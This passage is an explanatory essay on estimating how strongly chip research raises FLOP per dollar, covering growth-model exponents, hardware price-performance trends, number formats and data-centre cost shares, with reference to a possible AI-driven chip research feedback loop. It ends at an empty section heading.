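# Returns to chip research: estimating the exponent r for FLOP per dollar and lowering it for used-up easy gains and physical limits

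## What the exponent r is and what it is used for

Research on computer chips has made computing cheaper for more than half a century. The exponent r measures how much cheaper it gets for a given amount of added research. Each time the world's accumulated chip research doubles, the amount of computation that a dollar buys doubles r times. Forecasters of AI progress use r to turn a forecast of research spending into a forecast of computing prices. They also use it to study what would happen if AI systems took over chip research, so that better chips ran more AI and the extra AI designed still better chips. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* of 2023, a study of how fast AI might go from automating a little mental work to automating all of it, put r at about 5. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) adjusted that figure in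 several ways and still judged r to be comfortably above 1, the value at which such a loop starts to speed up.

### Growth per year and growth per doubling of research

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, and FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. FLOP per dollar, or FLOP/$, is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, an A100 (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia) rents for $1 an hour and does about 10^14 FLOP/s. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so a dollar buys about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP. A rental price has to cover electricity and upkeep as well as the chip. Davidson and colleagues also count running costs, so their FLOP/$ rises when chips use less energy per operation or become cheaper to make or run.

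People usually describe progress in FLOP/$ as a yearly growth rate, g. Davidson uses continuous rates, so 28% growth multiplies FLOP/$ by e^0.28, or 1.32, over a year. The doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by g, which is about two and a half years when g is 28%.

The exponent r measures how much FLOP/$ improves per doubling of cumulative research, however long that doubling takes, whereas g measures how fast FLOP/$ improves per year, whatever the cause. In a projection in the *Takeoff speeds report*, r is 5.2, a value Davidson took from graphics chips. When cumulative research grows at 4% a year, FLOP/$ grows at about 21% a year and doubles in a little over three years. If governments and companies then recognize the value of advanced AI and raise their spending until cumulative research grows at 17% a year, FLOP/$ grows at 88% a year and doubles roughly every nine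 months, although r is unchanged. Likewise, g may fall only because research is growing more slowly, so a falling g is not by itself evidence of worse returns.

The research input is cumulative, meaning that it counts all research effort to date, not just one year's spending. Davidson and colleagues define it this way because today's technology rests on everything researchers have done so far. A company that doubles its research staff overnight does not have chips twice as good the next morning. But 200 people working for a year supply twice the cumulative input of 100 people working for a year. If yearly spending suddenly began to grow at 17%, the growth rate of the cumulative total would catch up only slowly, and Davidson reckons that more than ten years would pass before FLOP/$ grew at the new pace.

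### The power law, and why each doubling costs more

Write A for FLOP/$ and R for cumulative research input. The relation between them is a power law,

A = c·R^r

where c is a constant that depends only on the units. Doubling R multiplies A by 2^r, which is the same as doubling A r times. Taking logarithms gives ln A = ln c + r·ln R, and differentiating with respect to time gives g(A) = r·g(R). Hence

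r = g(A) / g(R)

and anyone with a growth rate for FLOP/$ and a growth rate for cumulative research can estimate r with one division. Davidson sometimes puts the law as "an x% rise in cumulative input raises output by r·x%". That holds only for small x. At r = 5.2, a 1% rise in research gives about 5.2% more FLOP/$, but a 100% rise gives about 37 times as much.

Under the same law, FLOP/$ (A) doubles when total research to date (R) grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). The new research needed is a constant fraction of a growing total, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, or 14% more at r = 5.2. Starting from 100 units of past research, the next three doublings take about 14, 16 and 19 units at r = 5.2, and 100, 200 and 400 units at r = 1.

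| r | Rise in FLOP/$ when cumulative research doubles | Effort for each doubling of FLOP/$, relative to the last | Effort for the eleventh doubling, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 4 times | about 1,000,000 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | about 1,000 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 1.26 times | 10 times |
| 5.2 | 37 times | 1.14 times | 3.8 times |

Returns this good are compatible with the complaint that ideas are getting harder to find, because economists count a fixed percentage improvement as one idea. Many growth models assume that a constant number of researchers can produce such improvements at a constant rate forever, which amounts to an infinite r in the power law. By this measure, any finite r, however large, means that ideas get harder to find.

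The economist Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the assumption did not fit the United States, where research effort had risen enormously while growth rates had stayed flat or declined. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that since the 1930s American research effort had grown 23-fold, while growth per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 41. Defenders of the older models replied that research might be as productive as ever within each product line, with the extra researchers spread over more products. So Bloom and colleagues also examined individual technologies, and found that research productivity was falling in nearly all of them.

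Chips were their leading example. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last, much the same as in the bottom row of the table. By this measure chips had the mildest diminishing returns of any case in the paper. Their research productivity fell quickly because the industry added researchers quickly. For the productivity of the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies that each doubling takes about eleven times the effort of the one before.

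However, the closeness of the two 14% figures deserves less weight than it seems to, because Davidson took his research spending series from this same paper. The two estimates therefore share half their data, though they measure output differently, one by transistor density and the other by FLOP/$.

### The economists' notation: φ and λ

Economists usually start one step further back, with an equation for the rate of progress and not for its level. In the semi-endogenous growth model, in which technology improves with research effort but each further doubling needs more effort than the last, the equation is

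dA/dt = θ·S^λ·A^φ

where S is the research effort in a given year and θ is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) captures how past progress affects present research. Set λ (lambda) to 1 for the moment. Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives A^(1−φ) proportional to R, apart from a starting constant that matters less and less as research accumulates. So A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), and

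r = 1/(1 − φ)

which is how Davidson links his exponent to the literature. Bloom and colleagues write β for 1 − φ and find β = 0.2 for chips, so that 1/β = 5.

At φ = 1, each researcher keeps adding the same percentage to FLOP/$ forever. At φ = 0, where r = 1, each researcher adds the same absolute amount. If a year's work once raised FLOP/$ from 10 to 11, the same work later raises it from 100 to 101. Davidson's r of 5.2 corresponds to a φ of about 0.8, so a year of research adds more FLOP/$ in absolute terms than it used to, but a smaller percentage. Below φ = 0, even the absolute gains shrink.

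The other exponent, λ, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. Two teams may chase the same result, or a problem may be hard to divide among many people. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.75, a value that Bloom and colleagues try as a check, doubling the number of researchers in a year yields only 1.7 times the progress. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring such returns, cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research input, which suggests the effect is real.

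Estimating the overall return from historical data doesn't require a value for λ, because the data determine the product r·λ. Davidson makes this point about software, and the same argument can be applied to chips. If λ is 1, the data give r = 5.2. If λ is 0.75, they give r = 6.9, and the product is still 5.2. The threshold for a self-accelerating loop concerns the same product, so the choice of λ doesn't affect whether the threshold is met, although a lower λ lengthens the delay before a rise in spending shows up in FLOP/$. Sources also define r differently. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, r stands for λ/β, which already includes toe-stepping. Davidson's r leaves λ out, so the two agree only when λ is 1.

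### Why r = 1 matters

As long as people do the research, cheaper computing adds few or no researchers, so a high r means only that research gives good value for money. Even with r at about 5, Davidson expected growth in FLOP/$ to keep slowing through the 2020s, because cumulative research was growing more and more slowly.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a "chip technology feedback loop" in which AI takes over the mental work of research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. The research yields better chips, which run more and better AI, which then does more chip research. Each round has more AI at work, but the next doubling of cumulative research also takes more work, so whether the loop speeds up depends on which effect is larger.

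An example adapted from the *Takeoff speeds report* shows where the balance lies. Suppose 1,000 AI systems do all the world's chip research, the budget for running them stays fixed, and they double cumulative research input in their first year. The second doubling needs twice as much work as the first.

- If r = 1, FLOP/$ has doubled. The same budget runs 2,000 systems, and the second doubling takes exactly a year, like the first.
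- If r = 2, FLOP/$ has quadrupled. The budget runs 4,000 systems, the second doubling takes six months, and the third takes three.
- If r = 0.5, FLOP/$ has risen by only 41%. The budget runs about 1,400 systems, the second doubling takes 17 months, and the third takes two years.

The example assumes that new chips arrive all at once at the end of each doubling, but the threshold is still r = 1 if chips improve continuously. If the research done per year is proportional to A, and A is proportional to R^r, then the growth rate of cumulative research R is proportional to R^(r−1). As research accumulates, that rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1.

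When r is above 1, the equations reach infinity in a finite time, as Epoch AI notes for the software version of the loop. No physical process can do that. Davidson and colleagues expect r to drop below 1 as a technology nears its physical limits, which would make the acceleration only one part of an S-shaped curve.

Passing the threshold also doesn't determine how fast progress is. At r = 1.1 progress accelerates, but each doubling of cumulative research takes only 7% less time than the one before, so if the first took a decade, the second would take more than nine years. The length of the first doubling depends not only on r but on how many AI systems are at work and how much research has already been done. The example also makes other optimistic assumptions, namely that AI does all chip research, never has to wait for laboratories or equipment, and can run on a new chip as soon as it is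 designed.

### From the 2023 report to the 2025 note

The exponent r is one of many parameters in Davidson's 2023 framework. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where he then worked, describes the framework as a simulated economy that combines software research, hardware research and rising spending on AI training runs. r governs the hardware part, and Davidson called the numbers in that part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

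In the 2025 note, Davidson and colleagues ask a narrower question, whether AI progress would accelerate once AI does all the work of improving AI, so it matters much more whether r is above or below 1. They too call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. They start with an r of about 5 for all research input, cut it to 3 by counting only human thinking, double it to 6 because better chips also make AI more capable, and lower it to 4 to account for the easy gains that researchers will already have taken. They then make a further, unquantified cut for the limits that experts see in current chips. That last cut would have to be three quarters to bring r from 4 down to 1, which they think is unlikely. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, they put the chance that the chip technology loop would accelerate by itself at very roughly 65%.

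## Measuring how fast FLOP per dollar grows

The exponent r is proportional to g, the growth rate of FLOP/$, so if g is a third lower than researchers think, r is a third lower too. Estimates of g for graphics and AI chips over the past two decades range from about 15% to 40% a year. Much of the spread comes from choices about which chips to count, how to measure their speed, whose prices to use, and which years to cover.

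### From a list of chips to a growth rate

The usual procedure starts with a list of chips, each with a release date, a price and a peak speed. Speeds come from the makers' data sheets. Prices are harder to find, and Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a dataset of more than 180 AI chips, uses release prices from news coverage and archives of old prices. The next step is to convert every price to the dollars of a single year, because inflation would otherwise hide part of the gain. Dividing speed by price then gives FLOP/s per dollar.

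Steady percentage growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so researchers fit the line

log10(FLOP/s per dollar) = a + b·t

where t is the release date in years. The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, gained per year. Multiplying b by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, gives g, and the doubling time follows from g.

Suppose FLOP/s per dollar doubles every 2.46 years. Then g = 0.693/2.46 = 0.28, or 28%, and the slope b is 0.122. Many publications would report this trend as 32% a year, the gain over a full year, so percentages from different sources can be compared only after they are converted to the same convention.

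Multiplying a chip's FLOP/s per dollar by its assumed lifetime in seconds gives FLOP/$. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) uses two years, or about 63 million seconds. Assuming the same lifetime for every chip multiplies all the values by the same constant, so the growth rate g is the same for both measures. Most of the series below use purchase prices and leave out running costs such as electricity.

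### Graphics chips from 2006 to 2021

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), writing for Epoch AI, fitted such a line to 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but the chips became the main hardware for machine learning because they do many calculations at once. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu merged two existing collections, of 223 and 413 GPUs, and removed the duplicates. They dropped GPUs from before 2006, partly because they could not check the speeds against data sheets and partly because GPUs that old could not run general-purpose programs. They measured speed by the peak rate in FP32, a format that stores each number in 32 bits.

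| GPUs | Number | Doubling time (95% interval) | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 470 | 2.46 years (2.24 to 2.72) | 28% |
| Models common in machine-learning research | 26 | 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13) | 33% |
| Best FLOP/s per dollar in each month | 57 | 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52) | 23% |

FLOP per dollar probably grew faster in the machine-learning group partly because laboratories changed which GPUs they bought. The group's older GPUs were middling value for their time, while its newest were among the best, which makes the fitted line steeper. The group also has only 26 GPU models, so its uncertainty interval is wide and easily includes the figure for all GPUs.

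Any error in the trend for the best-value group would be in the other direction. That group leaves out weak models, and its trend rises more slowly than the one for all 470 GPUs, so the typical GPU must have been catching up with the leaders. A firm that can always buy the best chip on the market would see the slower rate. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years for the underlying hardware progress and judged anything below 2 or above 3 years implausible. They also found much the same trend in speed among 1,848 GPUs, many of which had no known price, so requiring a price doesn't seem to have skewed the sample.

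### Weighting chips by spending, 2023 to 2025

In that dataset a GPU that hardly anyone bought counts as much as a bestseller. A newer series from Epoch AI instead asks what the average dollar bought. For each quarter from early 2023 to late 2025, it multiplies each chip's performance by the number sold, adds up the results for 24 kinds of AI chip, and divides by the total spent on them in constant 2025 dollars:

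performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units) / Σ(price × units)

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP).

A straight-line fit to the logarithms of the twelve quarterly values gives growth of about 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. These are ordinary annual percentages. The equivalent g, which can be compared with Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 28%, is ln(1.49), or 40%, with an interval of 31% to 51%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, still gives 49%. The underlying series stops at the end of 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete.

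Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to its next generation, Blackwell. The fit therefore depends largely on one change of generation. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the first and last quarters, and comparing only those two gives growth of 40% a year, or a g of 34%. A comparison over a longer period gives a higher g. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, has about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 and costs 5.5 times the P100's launch price after inflation. That is a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar over about nine years, which again gives a g of 40%, though this compares only two chips.

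Nvidia's prices dominate the average. In the last quarter of 2025, about 80% of the spending in the series went to its H100/H200, GB200 and GB300 chips. Google's TPU v6e provided about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's profit margin, and Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. A shift of spending towards Google's chips would therefore raise the average even if no chip improved.

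Sales to China had a smaller effect. Nvidia's H20, which it designed to comply with American export limits, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It made up a tenth of spending in the third quarter of 2024 and lowered that quarter's average by about 8%. By the end of 2025 it had disappeared from the sales figures, which raised the average again without any technical progress.

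### How number formats change the result

Neural networks work well with less precise numbers than scientific programs need, so chipmakers have added circuits for 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats of these lengths, while INT8 and INT4 hold whole numbers. Shorter numbers need less chip area and memory. Many of these chips also have tensor cores, which specialize in multiplying matrices, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation.

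In its 2023 study of AI chips, Epoch AI estimated that tensor cores and shorter number formats together made a chip about 8 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, 13 times as fast in INT8 and 18 times as fast in INT4. These are averages from limited data, and the H100's speedups over FP32 were larger, at about 15 times in FP16 and 30 times in INT8. An eightfold speedup is three doublings, which would take more than seven years at one doubling every 2.46 years. If a series began with FP32 in 2006 and ended with FP16 on tensor cores in 2021, the switch would add 14 percentage points to g, raising it from 28% to 42%.

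The growth rate hardly depends on the number format, provided the series uses only one. For the 91 GPUs with known FP16 speeds and prices, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found a doubling time of 2.3 years, with an interval of 1.7 to 3.6. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found the same doubling time for 16-bit speed without prices, and a similar trend in 32-bit speed. Bergal's 2019 estimates differed sharply by format, doubling every 4.4 years in FP32 and every 1.8 years for an FP16 instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that the FP16 figure was unreliable because it rested on nine data points. So a series in FP32 leaves out much of what AI developers gained, and a series that switches formats partway counts what may be a one-off gain as yearly growth.

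Multiplying by bit length, as TPP does, partly corrects for the use of shorter number formats. The H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second in FP16 and 1,980 trillion in INT8. Multiplying each figure by its bit length gives 15,840 trillion, so TPP doesn't count a doubling of speed that comes from halving the bits. But the H100 is 15 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, and the shorter format accounts for only a factor of two. TPP still counts the remaining factor of about seven, which comes from tensor cores and other features of the design.

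A raw count of operations would treat a move from FP8 to FP4 as another doubling, which would add 23 percentage points to g over a three-year window. The value of the extra speed depends on the job, since developers often need higher precision to train a model than to run it. The ranking of chips also depends on the format. In 2023 AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX had the best FP32 price-performance in Epoch AI's data, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as many INT4 operations per dollar.

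### Peak speeds and actual prices

All these series use peak speeds, which real programs never sustain. Epoch AI cites 20% to 70% of peak for training AI models and 5% to 20% for common supercomputer tasks. This shortfall affects g only if it changes over time. If chips went from achieving 50% of peak to 40% over five years, true growth would be more than 4 percentage points a year lower than growth calculated from data sheets. The share of peak that chips achieve may be falling, because processors do no arithmetic while they wait for data, and the capacity and bandwidth of AI chips' memory have doubled only about every four years, compared with every 2.3 years for the chips' speed.

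More recent evidence points the other way for at least one kind of work, running AI agents. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* page listed a new index of how well chips run trained AI models, which accounts for memory and the links between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents therefore rose about 77% per unit of peak speed, a gain that a measure based on FLOP/s doesn't capture. However, these figures are totals and don't show how much the capacity cost.

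Prices are even less certain than speeds, because large buyers negotiate in private and most AI chips have no single list price. Epoch AI estimated prices for its spending-weighted series from reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders. It put the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, the same chip delivered about 25% more FLOP per dollar in late 2025 than in early 2023, a gain that didn't come from research. The series uses a single fixed price for every other chip, so it misses any later discounts.

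The choice of inflation index matters less over short periods. The spending-weighted series grows 49% a year with an inflation adjustment and 45% without one. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses US consumer prices, on the grounds that no index exists for AI goods and that consumer prices at least show what else the money could have bought. For another series, Epoch AI divides the price of a whole Nvidia server by the eight GPUs inside and adjusts the result with an index of producer prices in the data industry. The server price includes the networking hardware that a bare chip needs to do much useful work.

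Rental prices avoid having to guess a chip's lifetime, but they include the cloud company's profit. Epoch AI used them for chips that nobody could buy, such as Google's, after assuming that the cloud company kept 40% as profit. Rental prices also respond to competition, and a drop caused by new rivals can look like a burst of technical progress. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) tracked what Amazon charged British customers for cloud computing and found that prices fell fastest around late 2013, when new rivals entered the market.

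### Moving the start and end years

Coyle and Hampton also refitted Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 470 GPUs with a line that could bend at the start of 2015. Before the bend the slope was 0.142 orders of magnitude a year, and after it 0.081. The doubling time rose from 2.1 to 3.7 years, and g fell from 33% to 19%. The figure of 28% for the whole period is therefore an average of a fast stretch and a slow one. (Their tables give the slopes as 14% and 8% a year, but these are base-10 logarithms. In ordinary terms, 0.081 means growth of 21% a year.)

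The slowdown is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain: the 95% interval for the later g is roughly 12% to 26%. Its date is also uncertain. Coyle and Hampton chose 2015 largely to space their break points evenly, rather than estimating the year from the data. The summary of their working paper dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but the summary of the journal version, *21st century progress in computing*, dates it to 2010.

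Growth slowed much more for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. Averaged over four standard benchmarks, g fell from 45% in 2000–2005 to 21% in the next decade and 3% after 2015. By then a growing share of heavy computing had moved to GPUs, so a series for computing as a whole depends on how much weight each type of chip gets. Coyle and Hampton lacked sales figures, so they tried several assumptions about GPUs' share of use. Combined g after 2015 was 4% if that share was 5% by 2022, and 19% if it was 50%.

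The figures of 19% after 2015 and 40% since 2023 don't show that progress has sped up again, because the later one covers data-centre chips and counts the gains from tensor cores, while the earlier one covers all kinds of GPU and leaves those gains out. For estimating r, it is safest to take g from the same years as the growth of research, and from a period long enough to include several generations of chips.

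### Slowing down, or faster than exponential?

Researchers disagree even about whether growth is slowing or accelerating over the longer record. In *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found a slowdown. FLOP per dollar for the cheapest FP32 computing was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter century, so g fell from 58% to between 14% and 23%. AI Impacts saw no sign of further slowing between 2011 and 2017. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI progress described a similar change, with FLOP per dollar doubling every one to two years until the mid-2000s and every three to four years between about 2008 and 2018.

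The best source for the earlier period is Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which compiles the cost and speed of 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to modern computers. Early machines could only add, so Nordhaus linked a series of tests into one index, from addition time to benchmarks that run whole programs. To check the index, a colleague timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer. The machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand in this direct test, which is close to the index's 410 billion for so large a range.

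Nordhaus found that the cost of computing barely fell before the Second World War, with a sharp break around 1944 and uneven progress afterwards. By decade, g was 45% from 1945, 43% from 1955, 36% from 1965, 22% from 1975 and 74% from 1985. From 1995 it was 61%.

| Period | What the series measures | Doubling time | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1980 | Cost of standard computations (Nordhaus) | 1.9 years | 37% |
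| 1980–2006 | The same | 1.1 years | 64% |
| 2006–2014 | Peak FP32 speed per dollar, 470 GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 2.1 years | 33% |
| 2015–2021 | The same | 3.7 years | 19% |
| 2023–2025 | Peak speed times bit length, weighted by spending (Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | 40% |

The rows use different measures, and they switch from whole computers to graphics chips just when the slowdown begins, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable. But even the highest recent figure, which includes the gains from tensor cores, is well below the average for 1980–2006. The evidence for a slowdown relative to the 1980s and 1990s is therefore fairly strong.

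The opposing view is that such comparisons cover too short a period. The investor Steve Jurvetson argued in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) that any one technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and that the long trend continues because a new technology takes over each time. He pointed out that the Great Depression and the world wars did not visibly slow it. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to argue that recent GPU studies capture only the flattening end of one S-curve. It extends a chart from a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which starts in 1900 and shows the doubling time shrinking. By 2023 the curve implies a doubling every 0.93 years, or a g of about 75%. Extended to 2030, it predicts a gain of roughly a thousandfold, compared with tenfold for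 an ordinary exponential.

The data behind this curve are thin. The post adds only one new point to Kurzweil's chart, a $270 AMD graphics card, and its author fitted the curve by eye. A table added later mixes number formats. It compares the H100's much faster tensor-core speed with an AMD speed labelled FP8, though the text gives nearly the same number as the AMD card's 32-bit speed. In the comments, a former chip designer used a Wikipedia list of record prices to show that successive hundredfold gains had taken six, nine and eleven years, which means g fell from 77% to 51% to 42%. The list is also weak evidence, because AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* found that a 2017 version mixed peak and measured speeds and gave no clear reason for its choice of systems.

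Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the idea more carefully on six long series covering storage, data transmission and calculation. Five of the series reached back to the nineteenth century, and they kept only the record-setting machines. They rejected a plain exponential in all six. A curve whose doubling time shrinks steadily fitted better, but so did two ordinary exponentials joined at a single break, and there was not enough data to tell which was right. The choice matters for forecasting because a single break around 1944, like the one Nordhaus found, implies no further acceleration, while one of the smooth curves reaches infinity at a definite date. They warned that such fits to past data are unreliable for forecasting. Their data came from a compilation published in 2006, too early to show whether growth slowed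 afterwards.

The long record shows that computing improved much faster after World War II than before it, but not that improvement has kept accelerating since. Nordhaus's rates of improvement vary from decade to decade, which is evidence against a smooth curve. Acceleration alone wouldn't mean better returns either, since cumulative research may have grown faster. Jurvetson's point about the Depression and the wars is compatible with this, since a few years of reduced research barely change the growth of a cumulative total.

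The years since the LessWrong post allow a rough test. A doubling time of 0.93 years or less implies at least an eightfold gain between early 2023 and late 2025, but performance per dollar in the spending-weighted series rose 2.5-fold. The test is rough because that series follows the average purchase, while Kurzweil's chart follows machines that were good value for their time. For this difference to explain the gap, performance per dollar would have had to grow by a factor about three times as large for the best-value chips as for the average one, in under three years.

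## What a gain in FLOP per dollar is made of

In a footnote to their 2025 note, Davidson and colleagues list the gains that r covers: higher FLOP per joule (FLOP/J, the computation a chip does per unit of energy), cheaper chips ($/chip) and cheaper energy ($/J). These gains have different causes and limits, and only some come from chip research. The graphics-chip data behind the figure of about 5 leave out electricity. How much this matters depends on what a chip's users pay for.

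### The cost of one operation

The cost of a single FLOP is a sum:

cost per FLOP = P/(F·T) + e/E + B

P is the price of the chip, F is its speed in FLOP/s, and T is the number of seconds it runs before its owner retires it, so P/(F·T) is the chip's price per FLOP over its lifetime. Electricity costs e per joule, and the chip does E FLOP per joule, so e/E is the electricity cost per FLOP. B is the cost of cooling, buildings and networking per FLOP. FLOP/$ is one divided by the sum of these three costs, or 1/(P/(F·T) + e/E + B).

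*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives figures for the first two terms. An Nvidia H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023. Running at 700 watts for five years, it uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost roughly $3,000 at 10 cents each. At its peak 16-bit speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, it does 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP over the five years. Without B, the total cost is $33,000, so the chip does 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

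If FLOP/J doubled and nothing else changed, the electricity cost would fall from $3,000 to $1,500, the total would fall from $33,000 to $31,500, and FLOP/$ would rise by about 5%. Even a chip that needed no electricity would raise FLOP/$ by only 10%. If the chip were free, only the $3,000 for electricity would remain, and FLOP/$ would be 11 times as high.

In general, each cost counts in proportion to its share of the total. In growth rates,

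g(FLOP/$) = s₁·g₁ + s₂·g₂ + s₃·g₃

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares of chips, electricity and everything else, and g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the rates at which those costs fall per FLOP. Electricity makes up 9% of the H100's total. If FLOP/J grew at 26% a year while the other costs stood still, FLOP/$ would grow at about 2.4% a year.

The shares change as some costs fall faster than others. If the chip's cost per FLOP fell eightfold with no gain in FLOP/J, the H100's price would fall from $30,000 to $3,750, but the electricity would still cost $3,000. FLOP/$ would rise less than fivefold, and electricity would be 44% of the total.

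Engineers seldom improve one term alone. A new chip with twice the speed at the same price and wattage halves both terms and doubles FLOP/$. If it also draws twice the power, only the chip term halves, and FLOP/$ rises by 83%. Shrinking transistors has historically lowered both terms. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the FLOP/J of GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic, or a g of 26%, close to the 28% that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found for speed per dollar. Because FLOP/J and speed per dollar grew at similar rates, leaving electricity out of the historical data probably changed the estimate of r very little.

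It is also easy to count the same gain twice. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) illustrates price-performance with Intel's processors, whose prices fell 42% a year from 2004 to 2013 while their performance rose 29% a year. If these were separate gains, performance per dollar would have more than doubled every year, growing several times as fast as Coyle and Hampton measured for CPUs over much the same period. Most likely, the price figure comes from an index that already adjusts for quality and so includes the gain in performance.

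### Adding the data centre

A chip needs a server, a network, a building and a cooling system. Epoch AI modelled the yearly cost of an American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, all of it Nvidia's GB200 racks. The total is $8.5 billion a year, which includes the cost of capital and spreads the cost of equipment and buildings over their lifetimes. Electricity accounts for about $590 million of that, or 7%, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment that draws 71% of its maximum power on average, and cooling and other overheads that add 14% to that draw.

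For 2026 hardware, the best-known figures come from the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, a one-gigawatt data centre built on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, will hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. Electricity will cost $1.3 billion a year and depreciation six times as much, so electricity is about 14% of the two combined.

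| Case | Electricity's share of cost | Rise in FLOP/$ if electricity per FLOP halves | FLOP/$ if everything but electricity were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, 2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 9% | 5% | 11 times as high |
| One gigawatt of GB200 racks (Epoch AI) | 7% | 4% | 14 times as high |
| One gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks (Wccftech) | 14% | 8% | 7 times as high |

Running one gigawatt continuously for a year at about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $1.3 billion. Differences in electricity price and running time explain essentially the whole gap between the two electricity bills, so the higher share for Vera Rubin doesn't mean that the new chips waste more energy.

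The electricity bill alone understates the value of FLOP/J, because transformers, backup generators and cooling equipment have to match the power the computers draw. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else. With the yearly cost factors from Epoch AI's other model (24% of the purchase price for hardware, 13% for facilities), hardware costs about $7.2 billion a year and facilities about $1.8 billion. Electricity adds $0.6 billion. If FLOP/J doubles, the hardware costs the same per FLOP, and the whole $14 billion scales with power, FLOP/$ rises by about 14%, compared with 3% if only the electricity bill shrinks. Land and construction costs scale with power only roughly.

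But FLOP/$ rises by the full 14% only if the whole data centre becomes twice as efficient. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs use only about 40% of the power in AI data centres, and the rest goes to other processors, networking, cooling and losses. If only the GPUs became twice as efficient, power per FLOP would fall by a fifth and FLOP/$ would rise by about 5%.

The chips' lifetime T matters more than any of this. In Epoch AI's model of the GB200 data centre, the yearly cost rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Ho and colleagues put the useful life of a GPU at about five years, partly because newer hardware makes old hardware obsolete. Fast progress can therefore shorten a chip's useful life and make it a worse purchase than its price and speed suggest. A series that assumes the same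 lifetime for every chip does not include this effect.

### Profit margins

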